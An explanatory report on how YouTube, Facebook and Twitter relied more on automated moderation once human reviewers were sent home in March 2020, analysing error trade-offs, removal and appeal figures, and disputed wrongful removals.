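# The March 2020 shift to automated content moderation and its errors

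## How moderation worked before March 2020 and what the companies announced

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts to remove from an online platform. Large platforms relied on both software and people to do this until mid-March 2020, when, as COVID-19 spread, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter sent most of their human moderators home at a few days' notice. The companies let software make more of the decisions alone and told users to expect more mistakes. The change gave outsiders a chance to see what the moderators had been contributing. It also bears on the newer question of how far software can check the conduct of AI systems when no person reviews each decision.

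### From a flag to a decision

Companies reviewed a post when a user reported it or a program flagged it. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, counted more than three million such items a day on Facebook alone. Silver (2018), then Facebook's head of operations, described the company's review process in *Who Reviews Objectionable Content on Facebook*. Software routed each report to a team according to its language or the rule at issue. A reviewer, also called a moderator, then worked through a queue of posts one at a time, deciding whether each broke a rule. Sometimes the reviewer also saw the surrounding comments, since the same slur can be an attack or a term of pride depending on who uses it. Reviewers sent hard cases to specialists, and auditors rechecked a sample of decisions every week.

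If the reviewer found a violation, the platform removed the post, and the user who posted it could usually appeal. YouTube said it similarly used machine learning to find potentially harmful videos and send them to people for assessment. Software already removed some material without human review before 2020, mainly spam and nudity, according to Barrett. Hate speech and harassment typically still went to a person.

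Reviewers' decisions also served as training data for classifiers, which are programs that learn from such examples to score how likely a new post is to break a rule. Classifiers need fresh examples because slang, events and the rules change. In a press call on 18 March 2020, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected the company to miss little extra terrorist content in the near term with fewer people involved, but that over the long term "the training of the AI system degrades" (Facebook, 2020).

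Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Barrett multiplied that rate by three million posts a day and got 300,000 daily errors. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a person looked at every flagged item. Still, software working alone should be compared with a system that already made many mistakes.

### Matching, predicting and the choice of errors

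Some moderation software only recognises files that people have already judged, such as a copyrighted song or a known image of child abuse. It reduces each new upload to a short digital fingerprint and compares that with the fingerprints of the judged files. This works well for copies but cannot identify new material. Its mistakes tend to involve context, such as flagging a news report that includes a clip from a listed propaganda video. Roberts (2020), in *Digital Humanity*, put "already known-bad material" among the high-volume content that automated tools can find and remove, though she called the tools imperfect and blunt.

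A classifier has the harder job of predicting whether a post that nobody has judged breaks a rule. It gives each post a score, and the platform removes posts that score above a chosen threshold or sends them to a reviewer. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removed.

A classifier can wrongly flag only a small share of permitted posts and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose that 10,000 of 1,000,000 posts break a rule, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 9,000 posts correctly and 9,900 wrongly. If the platform removes everything flagged, only about 48% of the removals are correct, a measure called precision. Precision is this low because permitted posts outnumber rule-breaking ones by 99 to 1.

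The table adds two variations, also invented. In one, the platform raises the threshold, so the classifier catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent posts. In the other, the platform keeps the original threshold and has a reviewer check every flag, and the reviewer is wrong in one case out of ten.

| Arrangement | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Missed violations | Precision | Recall |
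|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, original threshold | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 48% | 90% |
| Classifier alone, higher threshold | 6,000 | 990 | 4,000 | 86% | 60% |
| Original threshold, then a reviewer | 8,100 | 990 | 1,900 | 89% | 81% |

Raising the threshold cuts wrongful removals to 990, the same number as with a reviewer, but leaves more than twice as many violations up. If the reviewer is removed and the threshold stays the same, wrongful removals rise tenfold, while missed violations fall because no reviewer mistakenly clears them. A platform that loses its reviewers can adjust the threshold to reduce one kind of error, but this increases the other, and with the same classifier it cannot match the results in the bottom row.

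Google, which owns YouTube, wrote in *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* that its systems were less "accurate or granular" than reviewers and that it had deliberately configured them to identify content that *may* violate its policies. That setting makes sense when reviewers check what the software flags, but it leads to wrongful removals when the software deletes content itself. In Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued that moderation at scale always involves choosing which errors to make, and that the platforms had now chosen to err towards removing too much. Her description fits YouTube better than Facebook, where Zuckerberg also expected to catch less in the categories he considered less urgent.

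### The reviewers and the lockdowns

Barrett put the workforce at 15,000 people for Facebook and Instagram, about 10,000 for YouTube and other Google products, and about 1,500 for Twitter, or some 26,500 in all. An update to Silver's article gives a larger number, "over 30,000" for Facebook alone, but it includes everyone who worked on safety and security, only about half of whom reviewed content.

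Most reviewers worked for outside firms, in countries including the Philippines, India, Ireland and the United States. The NZ Herald reported that nearly 15,000 Facebook contractors at 20 sites kept coming to the office until 16 March, after most of the company's own employees had left to work from home.

Several things made the work hard to move out of the office. It could involve looking at people's private accounts. Roberts described secure floors where workers could bring nothing in, software that the platforms had built themselves, and supervision that a firm could not reproduce in workers' homes. Zuckerberg's main worry on the press call was the effect of the material on moderators. Long spells of reviewing posts about suicide, for instance, are hard on people, and the offices supplied counselling and enforced breaks. Facebook also had to negotiate any new arrangement with the firms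 that employed its contractors.

These obstacles made home review difficult but not impossible. Facebook (2020) said in a May press call that it had at first shifted review to a smaller number of full-time employees, who were working from home. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee on 14 May, Facebook (2020) reported that a majority of its reviewers could by then work from home too. In March, the company seems to have been limited more by a lack of time and of control over other firms' workers than by any impossibility of home review.

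Events in the Philippines may have forced the timing. In mid-March the government closed off Manila, a city of some 12 million people, and put much of the surrounding island of Luzon, home to 57 million, under quarantine. The country competed with India for the largest share of outsourced moderation, and thousands of people in Manila reviewed posts for Facebook through contractors. Roberts, who studies this workforce, wrote on 17 March that most firms had no spare capacity, so losing a major site could lower the quality of moderation, and she thought this had already happened. Her inference is reasonable given where the work was done, but she had no count of the reviewers or decisions lost.

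### The warnings of March 2020

YouTube posted its notice on 16 March, according to the help page where YouTube (2020) logged its pandemic measures. It said that automated systems would start removing some videos before any person had seen them, and that users should expect more removals, including of videos that broke no rule. YouTube would not issue strikes for these removals unless it had "high confidence" that the video was a violation. A strike is a formal penalty, and YouTube closes channels that collect enough of them. Creators could still appeal, but would wait longer for an answer. Some videos that nobody had reviewed might also not appear in search or recommendations, a milder error that a creator could easily miss.

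Twitter (2020) made a similar distinction in an entry dated 16 March. It announced that it was using automation for a wide range of actions against abusive and manipulative content, but warned that software can lack the context that people bring, so it would not permanently suspend any account based on automated decisions alone. The policy still allowed software to remove posts or suspend people temporarily.

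Facebook's message changed over the week. On the evening of 16 March, Facebook (2020) announced in its running log of pandemic updates that it would send home all contract content reviewers with pay. It did not expect this to affect users "in any noticeable way", though it conceded that it might respond more slowly and make more mistakes. Two days later, Zuckerberg told reporters that full-time staff would take over the most sensitive categories, including suicide and self-injury, child exploitation and terrorism. He was adding people to this work because he feared that isolation would worsen depression, and he accepted that other categories would get less attention.

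By 19 March, Facebook's wording had changed from "may" to "we expect to make more mistakes". It would not review some user reports. People could say they disagreed with a removal, but Facebook would probably not look at the post again. In the same update, Facebook mentioned automated systems that would "disable accounts", but it did not promise to limit penalties as YouTube and Twitter had. WITNESS (2020), a human rights group that works with video, had asked for such a promise earlier that day.

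Users were already complaining. That week Facebook blocked links to accurate articles about the virus, including one in *The Atlantic* that urged social distancing, and marked them as spam. Roberts suspected a connection to the missing reviewers. KPBS's *Facebook, YouTube Warn Of More Mistakes As Machines Replace Moderators* reported that Zuckerberg denied this and blamed a technical error in a separate spam system. Outsiders could not check his explanation. The cause of a case from early April is also unclear. Facebook's software flagged posts by volunteers who were sewing masks for doctors and nurses. Barrett took this as proof that the company's warning had been right, but Facebook had also just banned mask advertising, so its software was enforcing a new rule with less human help.

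Zuckerberg told the US Senate on 10 April 2018 that, of the ISIS and al-Qaida content that Facebook took down, AI systems flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. The Counter Extremism Project, a group that tracks such material, disputed the claim the same day, saying it still regularly found extremist posts on the site, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook’s Problems?*. Both statements could be true. The 99 percent is a proactive detection rate, the share of posts acted on that the platform found before a user reported them. It excludes posts that Facebook never found and does not measure how many innocent posts the software flagged.

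When a reporter asked in March 2020 how far Facebook would rely on AI, Zuckerberg pointed to the share of removed posts that Facebook had flagged before users reported them as a guide to what it would miss. The NZ Herald gave these rates as about 95 percent for categories such as nudity and terrorism, about 80 percent for hate speech and 16 percent for bullying and harassment. The rates show where Facebook depended on user reports, but they are a poor guide to how software would perform alone, because a reviewer may have confirmed any of those flags before the post came down.

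Zuckerberg had been more careful about hate speech in 2018. He told the senators he was optimistic that tools able to handle its nuances would arrive within five to ten years, but "today, we are just not there on that". The pandemic came less than two years later. Douek found the platforms' new humility out of character, since they usually presented AI to lawmakers as a kind of panacea. That description only partly fits Zuckerberg's testimony, because he had admitted that AI was weak on hate speech, the category where judgment matters most. Douek wanted legislators who were drawn to automated moderation to remember the warnings. She also urged the companies to keep data on what she called a natural experiment and let academics study it.

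In April 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, credited YouTube and Twitter for limiting penalties but warned that measures adopted in a crisis often outlast it. It called on the platforms to commit immediately to restoring and expanding human review when the emergency eased. Until then, it wanted them to tell users clearly why a post had been removed and to offer a simple way to reverse mistakes. Facebook had already told its users that a second review was unlikely. EFF also asked the platforms to publish how many posts they removed and how many accounts they suspended, for what reasons and at whose request.

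## YouTube from April to September 2020

In late August 2020, YouTube released its figures for April to June, its first full quarter with far fewer reviewers at work. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains the company's approach. YouTube used software to "cast a wider net", knowing that it would remove many videos without human review, including some that broke no rule. The alternative was to remove only what the remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept its decisions accurate but left more rule-breaking videos up.

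YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular, because it wanted to catch as many violations there as it could. Removals of videos that its software flagged in these two areas more than tripled. The removed videos included dares, challenges and other innocently posted videos that might endanger children. YouTube did not say whether it had lowered its thresholds in these areas or had only stopped asking people to confirm what the software flagged.

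### Removals and appeals

The totals in the first three rows below come from *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (Tubefilter, 2020). The percentages are calculated from those totals.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
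| Reinstatement rate (share of appeals) | 25% | 50% |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Reinstatements almost quadrupled because YouTube removed 1.9 times as many videos and creators' appeals were twice as likely to succeed. The share of removals that creators appealed stayed near 2.8%.

YouTube wrote that it had removed "more than double" the previous quarter's number, which slightly overstates the increase shown by its totals. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gave a first-quarter figure of 5.6 million, which would make the statement barely true, but Tubefilter and the advertising research service WARC both gave 6.1 million.

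The first quarter of 2020 also makes the increase look larger because removals were unusually low, about two million below normal according to WARC. YouTube had removed 8,988,500 videos in April to June 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). Removals in the same months of 2020 were 27% higher than that, but 87% higher than in the first quarter. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) cites a figure of 9.3 million for the last quarter of 2020, after YouTube had begun bringing reviewers back. Part of the jump may therefore have been a return to the usual level, though that alone would not explain why the share of appeals that succeeded doubled.

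Comparing appeals with 2019 is harder. In June 2020 YouTube stopped including appeals against actions other than removal, such as age restrictions, in the total, and it corrected the reinstatement figures for late 2019, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Both columns of the table probably use the new method. Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period* gives figures based on the old method, which imply that creators appealed 1.8% of removals at the end of 2019 and won 22% of those appeals.

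### How many removals were wrongful

According to Google's *Transparency Report*, appeals go to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision. YouTube in effect admitted a mistake each time it reinstated a video, so the 161,000 reinstatements are a rough minimum for wrongful removals in the second quarter. The figure is rough because creators have 30 days to appeal, so some of the reinstated videos were removed in March, and some removed in June were reinstated after the quarter ended. The senior reviewers will also have made mistakes.

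The overturn rate on appeals does not show how far above the floor the true number of wrongful removals was. In early March 2020, before the reviewers went home, YouTube's creator liaison, Matt Koval, had said that a "super high" overturn rate would suggest many errors, Tubefilter (2020) reported. A rate of 50% is certainly a bad sign. Applying it to all 11.4 million removals would give 5.7 million wrongful ones, but that would be a fair estimate only if creators had appealed at random. Someone who is sure of having followed the rules has much more reason to contest a removal than a spammer does.

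The next table shows how often each group of creators would have had to appeal to produce YouTube's totals, for three invented shares of wrongful removals. The calculation assumes that the senior reviewers always decided correctly.

| Assumed wrongful removals | Appeal rate after a wrongful removal | Appeal rate after a correct removal |
|---|---|---|
| 228,000 (2% of removals) | 71% | 1.5% |
| 1.14 million (10%) | 14% | 1.6% |
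| 5.7 million (50%) | 2.8% | 2.9% |

All three rows fit the published figures equally well. The last holds only if creators appealed about as often when YouTube was right as when it was wrong, which is hard to believe. The first holds only if most wronged creators appealed, which also seems unlikely because some had little to lose. To choose between them with any confidence, YouTube would have had to ask people to check a random sample of the removed videos, including those whose creators never appealed.

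The decision to withhold strikes makes the appeals even less informative. Under Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, a first strike stops a channel from posting for a week, a second stops it for two weeks, and three within 90 days close the channel. The March policy protected creators from these penalties, but it also removed one of their main reasons to appeal. Someone who had lost only a video with a handful of views might reasonably have decided not to appeal.

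If a larger share of removals had become wrongful, creators would probably have appealed more often, since people with a good case are more likely to complain. Yet the appeal rate barely changed, perhaps because a smaller share of wronged creators appealed. The delays that YouTube had warned of in March could also have discouraged them, although the company later said it had assigned extra resources to handle appeals quickly.

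In ordinary review, YouTube wrote, its reviewers clear millions of videos each quarter that its software has flagged. If YouTube had removed every flagged video without human review, it would have made millions of mistakes. Presumably it left many flagged videos up, since some reviewers were still working and it could require a higher score before letting the software remove a video alone.

It is also unclear how many removals involved no human reviewer. Software was the first to detect 10,849,634 of the removed videos, according to the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown*, or about 95%, but a reviewer may still have confirmed some of those decisions. Wrongful removals probably numbered well above 161,000 and could have run into the millions, and the public totals do not allow a narrower estimate.

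YouTube's appeal figures cover only videos, not the 2.1 billion comments it removed in the second quarter, three times as many as in the first. Channel closures stayed at about two million, but more than 90% of them were for spam, scams or misleading content, so the steady total is weak evidence of how YouTube treated other creators or whether it kept its promise to limit penalties.

### Which videos the software removed

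TheWrap reported that violent extremism removals rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, while child safety removals doubled. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* reported 3.8 million child safety removals, ahead of spam at 3.2 million and nudity at 1.7 million. If both reports are right, removals in the two sensitive categories together grew by a factor of about 2.2, so YouTube's "more than 3x" must refer to a narrower group of videos, perhaps those that software removed on suspicion alone.

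Hate speech and harassment, where context matters so much, accounted for few of the removals. A breakdown that MyJoyOnline (2020) published with the BBC's story put hateful or abusive videos at 0.7% of removals and harassment at 0.9%. Even if all of these removals had been mistakes, they would have totaled only about 180,000. The risk of wrongful removals was greater in child safety, where YouTube had knowingly accepted less accuracy across millions of videos. Medical misinformation is harder to assess because YouTube still counted it under spam and misleading content.

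YouTube later published estimates of the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos, which it calls the violative view rate. It explained in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* that reviewers label a sample of videos, which can include violations that the software never flagged. Google's *Transparency Report* gives an estimated range of 0.17–0.20% for the first quarter of 2020, 0.18–0.21% for the second and 0.15–0.17% for the third.

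Prevalence therefore did not visibly fall while the extra removals were happening, though they may have prevented a rise. Many of the removed videos had hardly any viewers, so taking them down could scarcely affect a measure based on views. The estimate also excludes spam. The shortage of reviewers affected the measurement too. Google acknowledges that it could not label every sample in the last two weeks of March and the first two of April, so the data for part of that time may be unrepresentative. When YouTube released the estimates in 2021, its product director Jennifer O'Connor would not commit to an outside audit but did not rule one out, according to Reuters' *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time*.

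### The return of reviewers

By September 2020 YouTube was bringing more people back to review videos. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, discussed the change with Alex Barker and Hannah Murphy of the Financial Times, who reported that the pandemic had put "some" of YouTube's 10,000 reviewers offline. *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation* (Low, 2020) reprinted their article. Tubefilter asked YouTube how many reviewers had gone home and how many had returned, but had no numbers to publish. Without those numbers, it is impossible to relate the rise in mistakes to the amount of human review YouTube lost.

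Mohan stood by the decision. He said software could not be as precise as people, so YouTube had chosen to err towards protecting users, even if that meant removing a "slightly higher number" of videos. "Slightly" understates the increase, which was from 6.1 to 11.4 million. He also pointed out, correctly, that 11 million was a tiny fraction of all the videos on YouTube, but this has little bearing on what share of the removals were wrongful.

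He defended the software for its speed, saying that more than 50% of the removed videos had come down before anyone watched them and more than 80% had fewer than 10 views. Other accounts of the same quarter give lower figures. Axios reported that 42% had no views, 24% had one to 10 and another 24% had more than 10. These add up to only 90%, so at least one is wrong. The BBC reported that three-quarters had 10 views or fewer, which would fit Axios's figures if the middle one should have been 34%. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020) gave 44% with no views and over 70% with fewer than 10.

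Mohan may have been counting only the videos that software detected first, but this would explain only part of the gap between his figure and the lower ones. If 42% of all removed videos had no views, and software had detected all of them first, they would still make up only 44% of the videos it detected first.

Even Mohan's figure does not show that YouTube was acting faster than before. In its change log, Google put the share of software-flagged removals that came before any views at 80.5% for April to June 2019 and 64.7% for the last quarter of that year. A different mix of videos might explain the decline, since child safety had overtaken spam as the main reason for removal. Speed is also useful only when the decision is right, because removing a video that broke no rule before its first view meant that nobody got to see it.

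Mohan said that software was good at finding videos that might be harmful but often less good at deciding which to remove, especially for hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. Claire Wardle, co-founder of First Draft, a non-profit that worked on misinformation, agreed that the software had improved at recognising violence and pornography. She thought it was nowhere near making sense of a three-hour conspiracy video, but added that "even humans struggle" with such material.

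### Choosing between errors

In 2021, Douek developed her March 2020 argument into a law review article. She argued that large platforms make so many decisions that they would make many mistakes even with unlimited staff, so they choose which kind of mistake to prefer whenever they write a rule or design a system to enforce it. She cited Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who had described policy teams comparing rates of wrongful removal in tests of different rules. On this view, the companies' conduct in 2020 was a more extreme version of what they always did, though it was unusual for them to admit it.

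Douek considered the choice itself "an unusually easy one", because if platforms had relied less on software, spam and dangerous misinformation would quickly have made them unusable. This argument is persuasive for spam, which software already removed by itself, but less so for a video about a dare that a classifier flags as mildly suspicious. YouTube could have kept such videos out of recommendations until a person could review them, and in March it had said it might do this with some unreviewed videos. Douek also described warning labels and reduced circulation as alternatives to removal, and argued that harsher measures call for stronger procedural protections. By that principle, YouTube was right to withhold strikes but should perhaps have been slower to delete doubtful videos.

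Douek's argument that some errors are inevitable does not excuse carelessness, though a company could use it that way. A platform can still make more mistakes than it should, and she wanted companies to be much more candid about their error rates. She also called hiring more reviewers an essential demand, even though it would never eliminate mistakes.

Her example of Facebook's ban on mask advertisements shows why the distinction matters. The software blocked the volunteer mask-makers and let scammers' advertisements through. A platform that makes both errors at once may simply have a poor system, which it could improve without trading one error for the other. YouTube openly said in August 2020 which way it had chosen to err, but it gave no estimate of how many of its 11.4 million removals were wrong.

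## Facebook and Twitter in 2020

From April to June 2020, Facebook acted on more than twice as much hate speech as in the previous quarter, but on only about half as many posts about suicide and self-injury. Rosen (2020), Facebook's vice president of integrity, explained the results in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*.

The first two columns below give the numbers that Facebook published that August. The last column comes from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020), except for the Facebook self-injury number, which comes from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (2021). Acting on a post usually means removing it, though Facebook also counts posts that it covers with a warning.

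| Posts acted on | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | 1.3 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 479,400 | 1.0 million |
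| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |

### Did the missing reviewers cause the falls?

Rosen wrote that Facebook relied heavily on people to review posts about self-injury and child exploitation. These reviewers also helped improve the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies of banned material. Once a reviewer has confirmed that a new image breaks the rules, software can remove its copies too, so one missed review may leave many copies online. Rosen said that Facebook had still dealt with the most harmful posts in these categories, but gave no figures by severity.

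The timing supports this explanation better on Instagram than on Facebook. Facebook acted on 5 million self-injury posts in the last quarter of 2019 but only 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, as Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) noted. Contract reviewers were away for only about 16 of that quarter's 91 days. Even if Facebook had acted on no posts during those days, at its earlier pace it would have acted on about 4.1 million over the quarter. Something else must explain most of the drop, and it may still have been affecting the numbers in the spring.

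Instagram had no such earlier decline. The data tables in Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) show that actions on self-injury content on Instagram rose from under 900,000 in late 2019 to 1.3 million in early 2020. They then fell 79% in the first full quarter without most reviewers.

The recovery is also consistent with a shortage of reviewers. In the last quarter of 2020 the numbers reached 2.5 million on Facebook and 3.4 million on Instagram. Rosen attributed this to "increased reviewer capacity" but did not say how many reviewers had returned. Facebook had also widened its rule in the third quarter to cover more kinds of graphic self-injury content, according to *Corrections and adjustments*, a log kept by its parent company, Meta. Some of the recovery probably came from this change.

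The log also records that Facebook had acted on some self-injury posts in 2020 under its rule on violent and graphic content, and recognised the mistake only after regaining some manual review in early September. The spring drop therefore partly reflects posts that the company acted on but counted in the wrong category. Meta does not say how many there were.

Actions against child exploitation fit the explanation less neatly, because they halved on Instagram but rose by 10% on Facebook. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, May 2020 Edition*, Rosen (2020) had attributed earlier increases on both platforms to better matching against known violations. Perhaps more of the material on Facebook was copies that software could recognise by itself, but the published figures do not separate copies from new images.

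### The rise in hate speech removals

Facebook attributed the rise in hate speech removals to better software. In the first quarter of 2020, it extended automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved detection in English, and in the second quarter it made further changes for English, Spanish and Burmese. Actions on hate speech had already grown from 5.7 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 9.6 million in the first quarter of 2020, so the trend began before the reviewers left. In May, Rosen presented automatic removal as a long-term plan that would free reviewers for posts needing more judgment.

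Hate speech removals held at 22.1 million in the third quarter and rose to 26.9 million in the fourth, as reviewers came back. Removals should have fallen if the reviewers' absence had been the main cause. A lasting change in the software seems more likely, though the pandemic may have sped it up. People may also have posted more hate speech, and the removal figures alone aren't enough to tell this apart from better detection.

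Facebook's proactive detection rate for hate speech rose from 89% to 95%, but this does not show that the software had become more accurate. The number of posts that Facebook found before users reported them rose from about 8.5 million to 21.3 million, while the number that users reported first stayed between 1.1 and 1.2 million. If the software had wrongly removed another million posts that nobody had reported, the rate would have risen slightly, because each mistake would have counted as a proactive detection.

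Not reviewing user reports also raises Facebook's proactive rate, since a reported post counts only if Facebook acts on it. Facebook had said in March that it would not review some reports. For self-injury posts, the proactive rate stayed at about 98% while the number of posts Facebook acted on fell by almost half.

### Appeals and prevalence

Facebook could not always offer appeals that spring, but users could register disagreement instead. Rosen said that the company looked at many of these disagreements and restored posts where appropriate. Meta did not count them as appeals until the second quarter of 2022.

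Facebook's data tables show that the number of appeals people made dropped from 2.3 million to 12,600, and the order of the rows indicates that these figures cover only adult nudity on Facebook. In a Politico article republished by the Hungarian government (2020), Mark Scott and Laura Kayali reported them as successful appeals, but they count all appeals, whether or not people won. The drop shows how sharply access to appeals fell, but it can't be used to determine whether Facebook made fewer mistakes or rejected more complaints.

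Appeals against Facebook's hate speech removals also fell, from 1.2 million in the first quarter to 29,900 in the second, according to ADL's *Facebook’s Transparency Reporting Continues to Obscure the Scope and Impact* (2020). The ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, was puzzled because removals had more than doubled. Facebook's decision to stop offering many appeals is enough to explain the drop. Because there were so few appeals, Facebook's figures can't usefully be compared with those of YouTube, which reversed half of the removals that creators appealed.

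The number of hate speech posts that Facebook restored without an appeal rose from 59,100 to 145,800, but in both quarters it was about 0.6% of the hate speech posts acted on. The share was higher for terrorism. Facebook restored 533,000 terrorism posts without an appeal, Gizmodo reported, or about 6% of the 8.7 million it acted on in the quarter. Facebook may have removed some of them in an earlier quarter, and it restores some posts because circumstances change, as Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains. Even so, terrorism enforcement appears to have gone wrong on a large scale, and the count leaves out any mistakes that Facebook never found.

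Facebook also put removals ahead of measuring prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. As a result, it had no second-quarter prevalence estimate for adult nudity or for violent and graphic content. When actions on violent content fell by 10 million, outsiders could not tell whether users were seeing less of it or Facebook was missing more.

Facebook reported the prevalence of self-injury content only as below 0.05% of views, so exposure could have doubled without changing the reported figure. Its first estimate for hate speech, 0.10–0.11% of views, covered the third quarter, too late to show the effect of the extra removals in the second. The estimate fell to 0.07–0.08% in the fourth quarter, but Rosen attributed the drop mainly to changes in how Facebook ranked posts in its News Feed.

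### Three disputed cases

On 17 March 2020, the day after Facebook announced that it was sending its contract reviewers home, it blocked links to legitimate news stories about the virus. Alex Stamos, its former security chief, wondered whether this was machine learning "going nuts with less human oversight", according to Gizmodo's *Automated Facebook Anti-Spam System Goes Hog Wild, Blocks Links Including Covid-19 Info*. Facebook's Guy Rosen denied any connection with the reviewers. An-Najah News, a Palestinian university's news site, carried his explanation that a system for removing links to abusive websites had also taken down many other posts, on all sorts of subjects.

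Facebook restored the posts later the same day (Associated Press, *Facebook bug wrongly deleted authentic coronavirus news*, 2020). The company's account is plausible because software already removed most spam without human review and the fault ended while the reviewers were still away. A full staff might have noticed the fault sooner, but this case is poor evidence of what happens when reviewers leave.

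Facebook admitted that its software had wrongly blocked volunteer mask-makers. Isaac, in *Facebook hampers do-it-yourself mask efforts*, interviewed organisers whose posts Facebook had marked as breaking its rules on regulated goods. Organisers in states including Pennsylvania, Illinois and California received automated warnings that they could be stopped from posting and their groups deleted. One page had more than 3,500 subscribers. Facebook apologised and said that its software for stopping sales of medical masks had "inadvertently blocked some efforts to donate supplies". A reviewer might have seen at once that nobody was selling anything, but Facebook did not say whether a person would normally have checked such posts.

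The closure of Syrian activists' accounts did more serious harm, though its cause is less certain. Solon (2020) reported for NBC News that Facebook had deleted at least 35 accounts of Syrian journalists and activists in two months. The count came from the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses in the war. One journalist who lost an account, Mohammed Asakra, documented bombings and the kidnapping of children. The Archive's founder, Hadi Al Khatib, thought Facebook's greater use of AI might be responsible and said none of the journalists had links to groups on the US government's terrorism list. Facebook was reviewing the closures but maintained that some of the accounts might have broken its rule against praising or supporting terrorist organisations.

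Facebook restored a large number of terrorism posts that quarter, which makes Al Khatib's suspicion more credible but does not show who or what closed these 35 accounts. Similar complaints long predated the pandemic. The International Press Institute, a network of editors and journalists, noted that Facebook had reportedly deleted dozens of Syrian opposition pages between 2011 and 2014. It also objected that the account holders in 2020 had no way to appeal.

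A Tunisian case from the same weeks shows why an error's timing alone is weak evidence that automated moderation caused it. At the end of May, Facebook closed more than 60 accounts in Tunisia, many of them, it said, for taking part in a covert political influence campaign. It had reviewed the network three times before acting, but about 20 of the closures were mistakes, which it blamed on a "technical error" and reversed within hours.

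### Twitter's thinner record

Twitter published its figures by half-year, so those for January to June 2020 include about ten weeks before the change. Over the half-year, Twitter acted against 35% fewer accounts for hateful conduct than in the previous six months, 34% fewer for abuse, 49% fewer for suicide and self-harm, and 58% fewer for sexual images shared without consent. It said the pandemic had caused "significant and unpredictable disruption" to moderation. These figures count accounts that Twitter suspended or required to remove a post, and do not measure how many of its decisions were wrong.

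Twitter locked or suspended 47% more accounts in the second half of 2019 than in the first, according to Axios' *Twitter details bans, data requests in transparency tool relaunch* (2020). For hateful conduct the rise was 54%, as Lokmat Times' *21% increase in account information requests from govts* reported. The 35% fall that followed almost exactly reversed this rise, so Twitter was acting against about as many accounts for hateful conduct as it had a year earlier.

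BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that the number of accounts Twitter acted against for hate speech rose by 77% in the second half of 2020, to 1,126,990, which implies about 637,000 in the first half. Twitter had broadened its hate speech rules that autumn, so the return of staff cannot explain the whole increase. Enforcement had also risen in some categories in the first half. It grew by 68% for child sexual exploitation, which Twitter attributed to larger teams and more capacity. Like Instagram's figures, this suggests that staffing mattered a great deal, though in this case staffing was rising.

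The Union of Jewish Students of France (UEJF), SOS Racisme and SOS Homophobie searched Twitter for a list of slurs and abusive phrases, then worked with lawyers to discard tweets that were not clearly illegal. UEJF's *La Haine en ligne se propage pendant le confinement* (2020) reports 3,278 such tweets from 5 February to 16 March and 4,715 from 17 March to 27 April, an increase of about 44%. The groups did not adjust for the total number of tweets, which may also have grown while people were stuck at home. Their keywords would have missed hatred expressed in less crude language.

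The groups then reported 1,110 of the tweets to Twitter and checked them three to five days later. Twitter had removed 126, or 11.4%. This rate covers only the tweets that the groups reported, although Scott and Kayali gave the impression that it applied to all the hateful tweets found. The study's category figures add up to 1,222 reports rather than 1,110, but using that total would lower the rate only to about 10%. The groups found that more tweets had been removed when they waited longer before checking.

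Twitter did poorly by removing so few blatant slurs within days, but the groups had not run the same test before the lockdown, so the result cannot show that losing reviewers made Twitter worse. The groups were also taking Twitter to court over its moderation. In a smaller test on Facebook, they found 78 posts by hand, and Facebook removed 53 of them, or 68%. Before the pandemic, the communication scholar Caitlin Carlson and a colleague had reported about 300 posts to Facebook, which removed roughly half, according to Gizmodo. The samples differ too much to show that Facebook improved, but the results give no sign that it had stopped responding to reports of hate speech.

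### The request for records and an early verdict

Much of this uncertainty might have been avoidable. On 22 April 2020, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, released an open letter in which campaigners and researchers asked the platforms to preserve evidence of what their software was doing. GCHR's *Call to regulate automated content moderation during COVID-19* (2020) reports that 45 organisations, including the Syrian Archive, and 31 individuals signed it.

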